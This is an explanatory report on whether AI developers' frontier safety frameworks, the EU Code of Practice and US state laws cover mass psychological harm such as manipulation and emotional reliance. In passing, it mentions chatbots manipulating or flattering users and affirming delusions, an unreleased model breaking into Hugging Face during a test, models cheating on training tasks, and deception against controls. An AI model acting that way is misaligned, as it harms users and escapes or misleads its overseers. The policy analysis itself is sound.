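# Should frontier safety frameworks count mass psychological harm alongside physical catastrophe?

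## What is a frontier safety framework, and what is mass psychological harm?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it will do when a model poses them. Anthropic and OpenAI released the first ones in late 2023. METR, the research organization that first proposed the idea, counted twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The names differ (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but most of the documents share a structure.

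Most of a company's safety rules are outside its frontier safety framework. Developers ban certain uses, train models to refuse certain requests and investigate abuse. The framework adds stricter rules for a few dangers, and a bad result under those rules can delay a release. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, a danger belongs in the framework when the model makes it worse than existing tools already do, the damage would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive suddenly or prove irreversible.

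Mass psychological harm occurs when very many people suffer serious distress, mental disorder or loss of control over their beliefs and choices. Developers work on this risk, but mostly outside their frontier safety frameworks.

### How a framework works

Biological weapons are the usual illustration. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company chooses a risk area, meaning a kind of ability that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Biology and chemistry together make up one of its three Tracked Categories, which are the risk areas with formal thresholds.
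2. It describes a path to that harm, which people in the field call a threat model. Here, someone with a basic technical background wants to make a known pathogen and lacks the know-how. The model supplies it, and attacks of this kind become more likely and more frequent.
3. It sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger precautions. A model reaches "High" if it gives such a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.
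4. It tests the model. The questions follow the making of a weapon from the first idea to its release, and include how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the automated tests leave doubt, experts and laboratory studies can follow.
5. It requires safeguards. At High, OpenAI will not release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, for example by making refusals hard to get around, watching for misuse or limiting who has access. At Critical, it halts further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

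Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same order but uses different terms. Google first analyzes the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause harm through one of them. It also sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL, so that a model does not cross the CCL undetected between rounds of testing.

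The tests are seldom conclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices build weapons. A credible path to harm and an inconclusive test were enough for the companies to act, without proof that a chatbot had helped anyone build a weapon.

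According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. That August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already revising the framework, so the 2025 wording may not last.

### What psychological harm is

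*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) defines psychological harm very broadly, as any negative effect on a person's mental or emotional well-being caused by a chatbot's actions. This covers everything from brief irritation to a breakdown. Distinguishing between passing distress, diagnosable disorder, and changed beliefs or lost autonomy helps in deciding what a framework should do.

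Passing distress is fear, shame, anger or grief that fades without treatment, though it can be nasty while it lasts. Chandra and colleagues surveyed 283 people who described themselves as having lived experience of mental health problems. They recruited only people who had already had a bad experience with a chatbot, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are. About half of the 290 incidents they analyzed interfered with daily activities. Reported effects lasted a few days (34%), a few weeks (28%) or up to a year or more (8%). These findings suggest that "distress" is too broad to be a single category, since some of the year-long cases were probably not passing distress.

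A diagnosable disorder is a condition, such as major depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, whose symptoms fit a recognized pattern, last for a minimum time and interfere with ordinary life. The minimum is usually two weeks for major depression and a month for post-traumatic stress disorder. Diagnosis takes a clinical assessment, and a company that reads conversations sees only signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure does not show how many users have psychosis, or how many developed it because of ChatGPT.

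People can have their beliefs changed or lose autonomy without suffering. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that offers facts to help a person make a good decision about their health with a model that uses fear to push them into a bad one. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence for the person to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment. They call even the attempt to manipulate a "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. An "outcome harm" follows only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

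If a chatbot talks someone into a terrible investment, they may feel great about it until the money is gone, so a mood questionnaire would not identify them as harmed.

### When the harm becomes "mass"

There is no agreed number for when psychological harm counts as "mass." The total harm can be large because very many people each end up slightly worse off, or because a much smaller number suffer severely.

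Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure small effects mainly because inflicting real harm on volunteers would be unethical, but also because low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society. Elections are probably the clearest case, since a shift in opinion too small for any one voter to notice can still change the result.

Grave harm to fewer people fits the word "serious" more easily than mild harm to many, and it looks more like what frameworks already count. Suppose ten million people sleep badly for a week, and ten thousand people have a psychotic episode. Both are mass harms in some sense, but hardly anyone would want the same response to them. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries would clearly cover thousands of suicides, if the company could trace them to a model. The definition leaves open whether a lasting psychosis is a "grave injury".

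### Four routes to the harm

The first route is manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs or behavior through deception or exploitation, in ways that harm them or others. A political operative might direct a model to run an influence campaign, or a fraudster might use one to win a victim's trust. A model could also use manipulative tactics that nobody asked for.

Coordinated harassment targets a particular person or community, unlike an influence campaign, which addresses an audience. A group, or one person with enough automated accounts, uses a model to produce threats, insults or humiliating fakes. Bengio and colleagues regard the misuse of AI for blackmail and non-consensual sexual images as well documented, though systematic data on how often it happens and how badly it hurts people remain limited.

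Traumatic content harms people when they see realistic synthetic violence or sexual abuse, or find themselves depicted in it. This overlaps with harassment, since a harasser can send the fake to the person it shows. But people can also be exposed without anyone intending harm. One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues asked a chatbot for the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases and instead got distressing personal material about patients.

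That incident is close to the remaining route, harm in ordinary use with no malicious user. Another participant described a chatbot that gave potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. This route also includes emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike chatbots, treats such dependence as plausible but notes that there is little long-term evidence, especially for adolescents. It more cautiously claims that dependence may make other failures worse, because people give more weight to bad advice from a trusted confidant than to the same advice from an impersonal tool.

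Existing frameworks don't easily cover psychological harm from ordinary use. OpenAI plans its safeguards around malicious users who exploit the model and misaligned models that cause harm autonomously. Manipulation, harassment and traumatic content can all fit the first category. But neither category covers a lonely person who talks all night to a chatbot that goes along with what they say, because the user isn't attacking anyone and the chatbot isn't carrying out a plan of its own.

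### Capability, propensity and reach

Much of the disagreement about frameworks comes from running together three properties of a model and its release.

Capability is what someone can get a model to do if they try. For biological weapons, capability is almost all that matters, because one capable model and one determined user could be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is also why testers remove a model's refusals before measuring its capability.

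Propensity is what a model tends to do in use. It can change a great deal while capability stays much the same. Between August and October 2025 OpenAI updated the default GPT-5 model in ChatGPT, and on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance the share of acceptable answers rose from 50% to 97%. The company had mainly taught an existing model to respond differently. (It picked the conversations because they were hard, so the first figure does not mean that half of all ordinary answers were bad.)

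Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a Google model used manipulative tactics and separately measured how much people's beliefs and behavior changed. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how well they worked. A developer that measures only one of the two could therefore misjudge the danger.

Reach is how many people use a model or see its output. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or one or two in a thousand, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. At the same rate, about a million of them would show such signs. Signs of attachment are not injuries, and ChatGPT's rate may not hold for other systems, but a rare problem can affect many more people as use grows, even if the model doesn't change.

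Frameworks set their thresholds mostly by what a model can do, and consider how many people it reaches only later, if at all. Google, for example, lists the scale of a release among the factors it may consider once a model has reached a threshold. This order makes sense for weapons. It also works fairly well for manipulation, because a more persuasive model is more dangerous if misused. But it works badly for ordinary chatbot use. A chatbot that flatters its users would raise little concern in a test of dangerous capabilities, and the result would be the same whether it had a thousand users or half a billion.

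### Four ways to "count" a harm

OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework but includes harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. It also routinely tests new models for emotional reliance. Whether OpenAI counts psychological harm depends on what "counting" means, and it can mean at least four things.

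The most demanding is a capability threshold. Once a model crosses it, the developer cannot release the model, or in some cases develop it further, without adequate safeguards.

A research category commits OpenAI to less than a Tracked Category does. It covers abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for a Tracked Category. OpenAI promises to work out how these abilities could lead to harm and to develop better measurements, and it may later make the area a Tracked Category. Nuclear and radiological threats are currently in a research category, which suggests that the label does not mean a danger is minor.

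A baseline safety test is a routine pre-release test outside the framework's thresholds. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a supplement to that model's safety document, lists both in one table with harassment, extremism and hate. OpenAI uses a language model to grade the answers. For emotional reliance, the grader checks whether an answer breaks the company's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The test measures the model's propensity to give such answers, and a low score does not by itself trigger the process that a dangerous biology result would.

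Finally, a company can monitor a model after release and collect evidence of harm as people use it. OpenAI prefers this approach for many manipulation risks, including influence operations, because it believes pre-release tests are not the best tool for them. Monitoring can detect the effects of a model reaching many people, which no laboratory test reproduces, but by then users have already been exposed to the model.

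## Which psychological harms do AI companies' frameworks cover?

Manipulation is the psychological harm that frontier safety frameworks have come closest to covering. OpenAI had formal risk levels for persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025, and Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Neither company has a threshold for mental illness or emotional reliance that arises from ordinary chatbot use.

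### OpenAI's persuasion levels

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), model autonomy and persuasion. It meant these to be the minimum needed to give warning of any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Persuasion covered using model-generated content, including conversation, to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. The category also included OpenAI's tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information).

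The worry was largely about cost. A polished podcast or a good one-to-one conversation with a voter takes a lot of human work, which limits how much strong persuasion there is. A model can produce everything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. So OpenAI graded models by the best human persuasion they could match:

- **Low:** a low-quality article. Such articles are everywhere already and have little effect, so OpenAI thought that cheap copies would change very little.
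- **Medium:** typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared a model at this level to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, useful to biased journalists, political campaigns and ordinary scammers.
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI thought a model like this could dramatically affect elections.
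- **Critical:** content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI considered this superhuman, and feared that someone could use it to control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored High or lower. A model that could swing a national election could not have been released until OpenAI had weakened that ability or blocked its use. OpenAI also planned to look for the worst case by testing versions specially trained for the misuse, without safeguards.

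OpenAI's persuasion thresholds rose with the strength of the persuasion and took no account of how many people it would reach. If the danger comes from volume, a million competent op-eds, each written for one reader, could do a lot of damage. But a model that writes them would have rated only Medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

The category also missed most of what a psychiatrist would call harm. OpenAI's examples were elections, scams and espionage. The Critical level required a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusion might meet part of that definition, since acting on a delusion usually goes against one's interest, but it can do serious damage while affecting only a small, vulnerable minority of its users.

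OpenAI called its levels speculative and said it would keep refining them. About sixteen months later it dropped the persuasion levels altogether.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has three Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set a high bar for severe harm (mass casualties or enormous economic damage) so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It says its other safety work deals with many harms below that bar.

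A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to a severe harm in the capability area, "enabled by frontier AI".
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. **Severe.** The area contains a plausible threat model that would create severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
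4. **Net new.** Nobody can currently bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI. The description includes the scale, the kind of attacker and the cost, so a familiar harm can qualify if AI makes it far cheaper or larger.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome happens, people feel its severe harms immediately, or those harms are inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them.

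Meta's framework partly informed this list, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI explains its removal of persuasion in only a few lines. It writes that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It doesn't specify which criteria they fail. The reference to severe harm suggests that severity was at least one reason, but persuasion could also have failed the criteria on measurement or speed.

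OpenAI's other reason is that many persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". That is a fair point about fake videos in an election campaign, for example, because one company's refusal achieves little if another company's model will make them. It is a weaker reason for having no threshold, because biological terrorism needs public measures too and OpenAI still has a threshold for it. OpenAI also promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches Critical.

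OpenAI cites no evidence in this passage that models were less persuasive than it had feared. In 2023, it considered a dramatic effect on elections enough for a High rating. Under its 2025 criteria, a manipulated election counts only if it leads to mass death, grave injury or enormous economic loss.

OpenAI did not make persuasion a research category either, although it did include nuclear and radiological threats. It has therefore not promised under the Preparedness Framework to develop threat models or better tests for persuasion.

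Two research categories still cover some persuasion. Long-range Autonomy, which covers models that can carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, includes successful social engineering where the attack needs it. Undermining Safeguards includes deception by a model that is working against the controls placed on it. Both categories cover deception only as a step toward some other disaster, not for its effect on the person deceived.

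OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, lists the measures that now address persuasion instead: the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI also mentions research on its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effect on emotional well-being. OpenAI is on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets technical standards for recording where an image or video came from, and has supported bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

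These measures are worth having, but they work differently from a Tracked Category. For a tracked risk, staff compile test results before release, and an internal group of safety leaders reviews them and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, overseen by a committee of the board. OpenAI also promises to publish the findings for major releases. By contrast, a ban on campaign use applies to customers, and an investigation usually starts when someone is already misusing the model. Neither requires OpenAI to assess, before a launch, whether the model has become too good at changing people's minds.

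OpenAI does still list harmful manipulation in its separate Frontier Governance Framework.

### The planned rewrite

OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because Astra, then an upcoming model, appeared to be near the Critical level for cybersecurity, and because another unreleased model had, during a test, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thought it fitted the systems the company was building.

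OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a plan to combine monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended and accept human oversight), and to apply all three during training as well as after release. None of the changes it describes relate to persuasion or mental health.

OpenAI does not seem to have released a new version of its framework by mid-November 2026. When it confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from October 7 to November 9, and none is a new framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the models released on November 17, covers the same three Tracked Categories as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the results. Both new models were rated Critical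 for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra was also rated High for self-improvement. Neither model was rated for persuasion.

The plan could still matter for psychological harm because OpenAI wants stronger evidence of how its models behave throughout training, whereas the 2025 thresholds almost entirely concern what models can do. A framework that weighed behavior could, in principle, also weigh a tendency to flatter users or agree with their delusions. This is only a guess about where a rewrite might lead. So far OpenAI has discussed behavior in connection with dangers such as unauthorized access, data theft and models that cheat on their training tasks.

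### Google's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold remains in version 3.1, from April 2026, and Google still marks it as exploratory. Google describes the danger as highly manipulative models "potentially being misused in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm".

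For each CCL, Google recommends how securely to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. For manipulation, it reasons that the harm would be slower and that society has workable defenses against it. OpenAI uses speed as one of its criteria for tracking a risk at all, while Google still tests for manipulative abilities and considers speed when deciding how well to guard the model. Google's approach seems more sensible, because slower harm gives people time to respond but is also easier to overlook until many people have suffered it.

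If a Google model reached the alert threshold for manipulation, Google would work with internal and external experts to assess how close the model was to the CCL, and would draw up a response plan. If the model reached the CCL, Google would release it to the public only after judging the remaining risk acceptable, using a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough). It would consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models can do, and how often and how badly similar misuse has happened before. Google could continue developing the model and using it internally without meeting these conditions, provided it considered the weights secure enough.

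All of this applies to misuse, which Google defines as "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". The manipulation CCL therefore requires a threat actor. It could cover a fraud ring that uses a Google model to talk thousands of pensioners out of their savings, but it would not cover a chatbot that encourages thousands of users to stop taking their medication when nobody has directed it to, even if those users end up worse off than the pensioners.

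Google's rules for updates leave a similar gap. The company repeats its full assessment for a new version of a model only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and only if the improvement could undermine the case for the model's safety. An update that makes a chatbot warmer, more flattering or harder to stop using might not add capabilities or improve performance, but it could still harm many people.

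Some other parts of the framework would suit these harms better. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, thresholds for risks that Google considers "significant" and that may appear at a lower level of ability than a CCL. Google has set them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, though it may add more later. Google also considers a model's propensities when it judges whether a misaligned model is safe to release, but it doesn't include them in its example considerations for misuse. So Google already has ways to handle less-than-catastrophic harm and to weigh what models tend to do, and it could extend both to psychological harm without inventing much.

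### Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large developers' frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts or does research on its own. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported broad industry agreement on those areas.

Only Anthropic gave a reason for leaving persuasion out. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about. Better research could remove that objection. It would not change OpenAI's position, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only casualties and economic damage, which excludes a manipulated election.

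The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025, and that xAI published in August 2025, had no capability threshold for persuasion or for harm to users' mental health. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's and Amazon's covered similar risks, but Microsoft added advanced autonomy and Amazon added automated AI research. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control over AI. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

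| Framework | Severe harm | Manipulation threshold | Mental health threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Catastrophic risks, including dramatic effects on elections | Four persuasion levels; no release above Medium | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | None; routine tests outside the framework |
| Google, April 2026 | Severe harm; for manipulation, misuse that causes "large scale harm" | One exploratory CCL, for misuse only | None |
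| Anthropic, October 2024 | Catastrophic harm, chiefly from weapons and automated AI research | None; capability too poorly understood | None |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025; xAI, August 2025 | Large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks and, except at Meta, autonomous AI | None | None |

Including a harm in a framework helps only as much as the commitment attached to it, and some of those commitments are weaker than they look. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but rolled this back in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

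The other two companies also take competitors' releases into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

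This reasoning could make a manipulation threshold ineffective fairly quickly, because a developer could nearly always point to some other persuasive chatbot. It is much less convincing for harm in ordinary use. A fraudster whom one company turns away will look for another model, but a lonely person isn't looking for a chatbot that will make them worse, so a safer one would probably protect them even if every competitor did nothing.

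### Where companies handle mental health instead

OpenAI's work on mental health is spread across its usage policies, its Model Spec and its baseline safety tests.

The usage policies set out what people may do with the company's products and what its models may produce. They include rules on content that encourages unhealthy emotional dependence.

OpenAI's Model Spec covers how a model should treat the person it is talking to. In October 2025, OpenAI updated it to make several goals more explicit. Its models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with distress. They should also respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. The exact wording may have changed since. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October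 2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including human agency and care, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Anthropic similarly tells its Claude models, in the constitution it published in January 2026, not to flatter users or try to make them reliant.

OpenAI also changed the product around the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and began routing sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones. Testing the model alone would not measure the effect of these changes, which may help a user in trouble as much as a better-worded answer would.

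OpenAI's baseline tests are the closest thing it has to a threshold for mental health. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. To build them, its staff mapped out the types of harm, wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, and had outside clinicians review the guides. The emotional reliance guide distinguishes healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model that interferes with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The mental health test covers only situations in which a user may be experiencing isolated delusions, psychosis or mania.

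OpenAI's tests cover a small part of psychiatry. The company started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common as emergencies and tend to be very intense. It left depression out of the new work because its suicide and self-harm tests already covered the most acute form. This is a sensible place to start, but most depression never becomes an emergency, and a chatbot that slightly worsened very many people's depression could pass all of these tests.

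The new tests also came too late to delay the launch of the August 2025 version of OpenAI's default model. They didn't exist at launch, and by the time OpenAI ran them on that version, people had been using it for weeks.

OpenAI has kept developing the tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes mental health benchmarks in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses, and separate safety tests for users under 18. The card puts the mental health benchmarks under "Health", beside a test of general medical answers, and the Preparedness assessment in a separate chapter. The separation has practical effects. When OpenAI found early signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it imposed extra monitoring and its strictest security rules on work with the model, and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met the new standard. It has not published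 a level of emotional reliance that would trigger similar measures.

Baseline tests can cover releases that the framework misses. OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to releases that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, so it might not cover a minor update to a chatbot's personality. The company intends to run its emotional reliance and mental health tests as a standard part of future model releases, whether or not a model is more capable than the last one.

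## How do laws, government evaluators and harm taxonomies treat psychological harm?

European rules come closest to treating mass psychological harm as a frontier risk. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess harmful manipulation, consider public mental health and report serious harm to even one person's mental health. The frontier AI laws in California and New York cover only weapons, certain crimes and loss of control, so they would miss almost all psychological harm. Both states regulate chatbots' effects on mental health through other laws, which mostly protect children.

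### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice explaining how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter briefing on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused to sign.

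The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't leave out manipulation because it is hard to measure or doesn't kill anyone. This is probably why OpenAI still lists harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework.

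Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples in the Code. Public mental health is one example. Others include violent, hateful or radicalizing content, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, so the examples also cover much harassment and traumatic content.

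The company then judges whether each possible risk is systemic. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the same text, includes the characteristics it should look for. Three are essential. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. Six more characteristics strengthen the case:

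- The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may appear only at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialize quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

Emotional reliance clearly grows with reach, but it usually develops slowly, and many people probably recover from it. That could exclude it from the harms OpenAI tracks, which must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the Code, a slow or reversible harm can still be systemic.

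The bigger obstacle is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. A small, cheap companion model can also flatter a lonely person, so a developer could argue that emotional reliance has little to do with frontier capabilities. That argument would fail if better memory, more natural voices and more skillful conversation make advanced models more absorbing, which they might. But the developer makes the initial judgment and has an obvious incentive to decide that the risk isn't systemic.

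Harmful manipulation doesn't have to meet this requirement, but the Code defines it fairly narrowly, as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition doesn't require a malicious user, as Google's manipulation threshold does, but "strategic" and "targeting" fit a propaganda campaign much better than a chatbot that agrees with whatever a distressed user believes. Harm from such a chatbot would have to qualify as a risk to public mental health.

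### What a signatory has to do about a risk

For each systemic risk, a signatory to the Code writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. Each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the Code has no EU-wide numerical threshold for unacceptable manipulation.

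The Code, however, covers capability, propensity and reach together, listing a model's ability to manipulate, its tendency to do so, and its number of users as possible sources of risk. It also allows a lighter process for a model that is as safe as an earlier one, unless the developer knows of a change in propensities that would materially increase the risk. A company that had recognized public mental health as a systemic risk might therefore need a new assessment for an update that made its chatbot more flattering but no more capable. Google's framework would probably allow that update.

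Companies and regulators are still working out how to test realistically for manipulation. The Code's signatories discussed this with the European Commission in March 2026, eight months after the Code appeared, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary from a digital policy project. The participants expected more work on the methods. They considered harm through chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. Testing one long private conversation is very different from testing a million social media posts, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

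CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that when the signatories met again on July 17, the EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, presented ways to learn from how people use a model after release. These methods seem especially useful for psychological harm, since a tester who talks to a model for an afternoon won't see what happens to a user after three months.

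The AI Office also discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach because a competitor has released something dangerous. It said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. OpenAI and Google both have roughly similar clauses, and using them routinely would undercut any manipulation threshold.

### Reporting harm to one person

The Code's incident-reporting rules have a much lower threshold than its rules on systemic risk. If a model's involvement leads to serious harm to one person's mental or physical health, the developer must report it within 15 days of learning of that involvement. The deadline is 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

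A developer must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even indirectly. A suicide or a stay in a psychiatric hospital after months of conversation with a chatbot could therefore be reportable. The first report must describe the chain of events and the model's part in it. Developers must also look for incidents themselves, including in news reports, police reports, social media and research papers. Filing a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which should make developers a little less reluctant to file one.

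The Code doesn't define serious mental harm precisely enough for developers to know which cases to report. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a service with 700 million weekly users would have about 490,000 who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. A developer that reported every such conversation would overwhelm the AI Office, but one that waited for a doctor to confirm the harm would report almost nothing.

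The AI Act itself also bans some manipulative systems, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which the Act's recitals say includes harm to psychological health. The ban applies if distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so the company need not have intended it. But someone would have to show that the technique was manipulative, and a chatbot that is merely too agreeable might not qualify.

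### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, which will start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

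California and New York now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. (Older guides, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give a New York threshold of 100 deaths, which the final version replaced.) A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

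1. The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
2. The harm would arise from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

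Fifty-one injured people is a far lower threshold than OpenAI's thousands, but it isn't clear whether psychiatric injuries count. AGORA's unofficial copy of SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define "serious injury", though other parts of the law use the phrases "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". A lawyer could argue that the legislature would have written "physical" here too if it had meant only physical injuries. The other side could reply that "serious injury" obviously means physical injury in a law about weapons, cyberattacks and rogue models. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same ambiguity.

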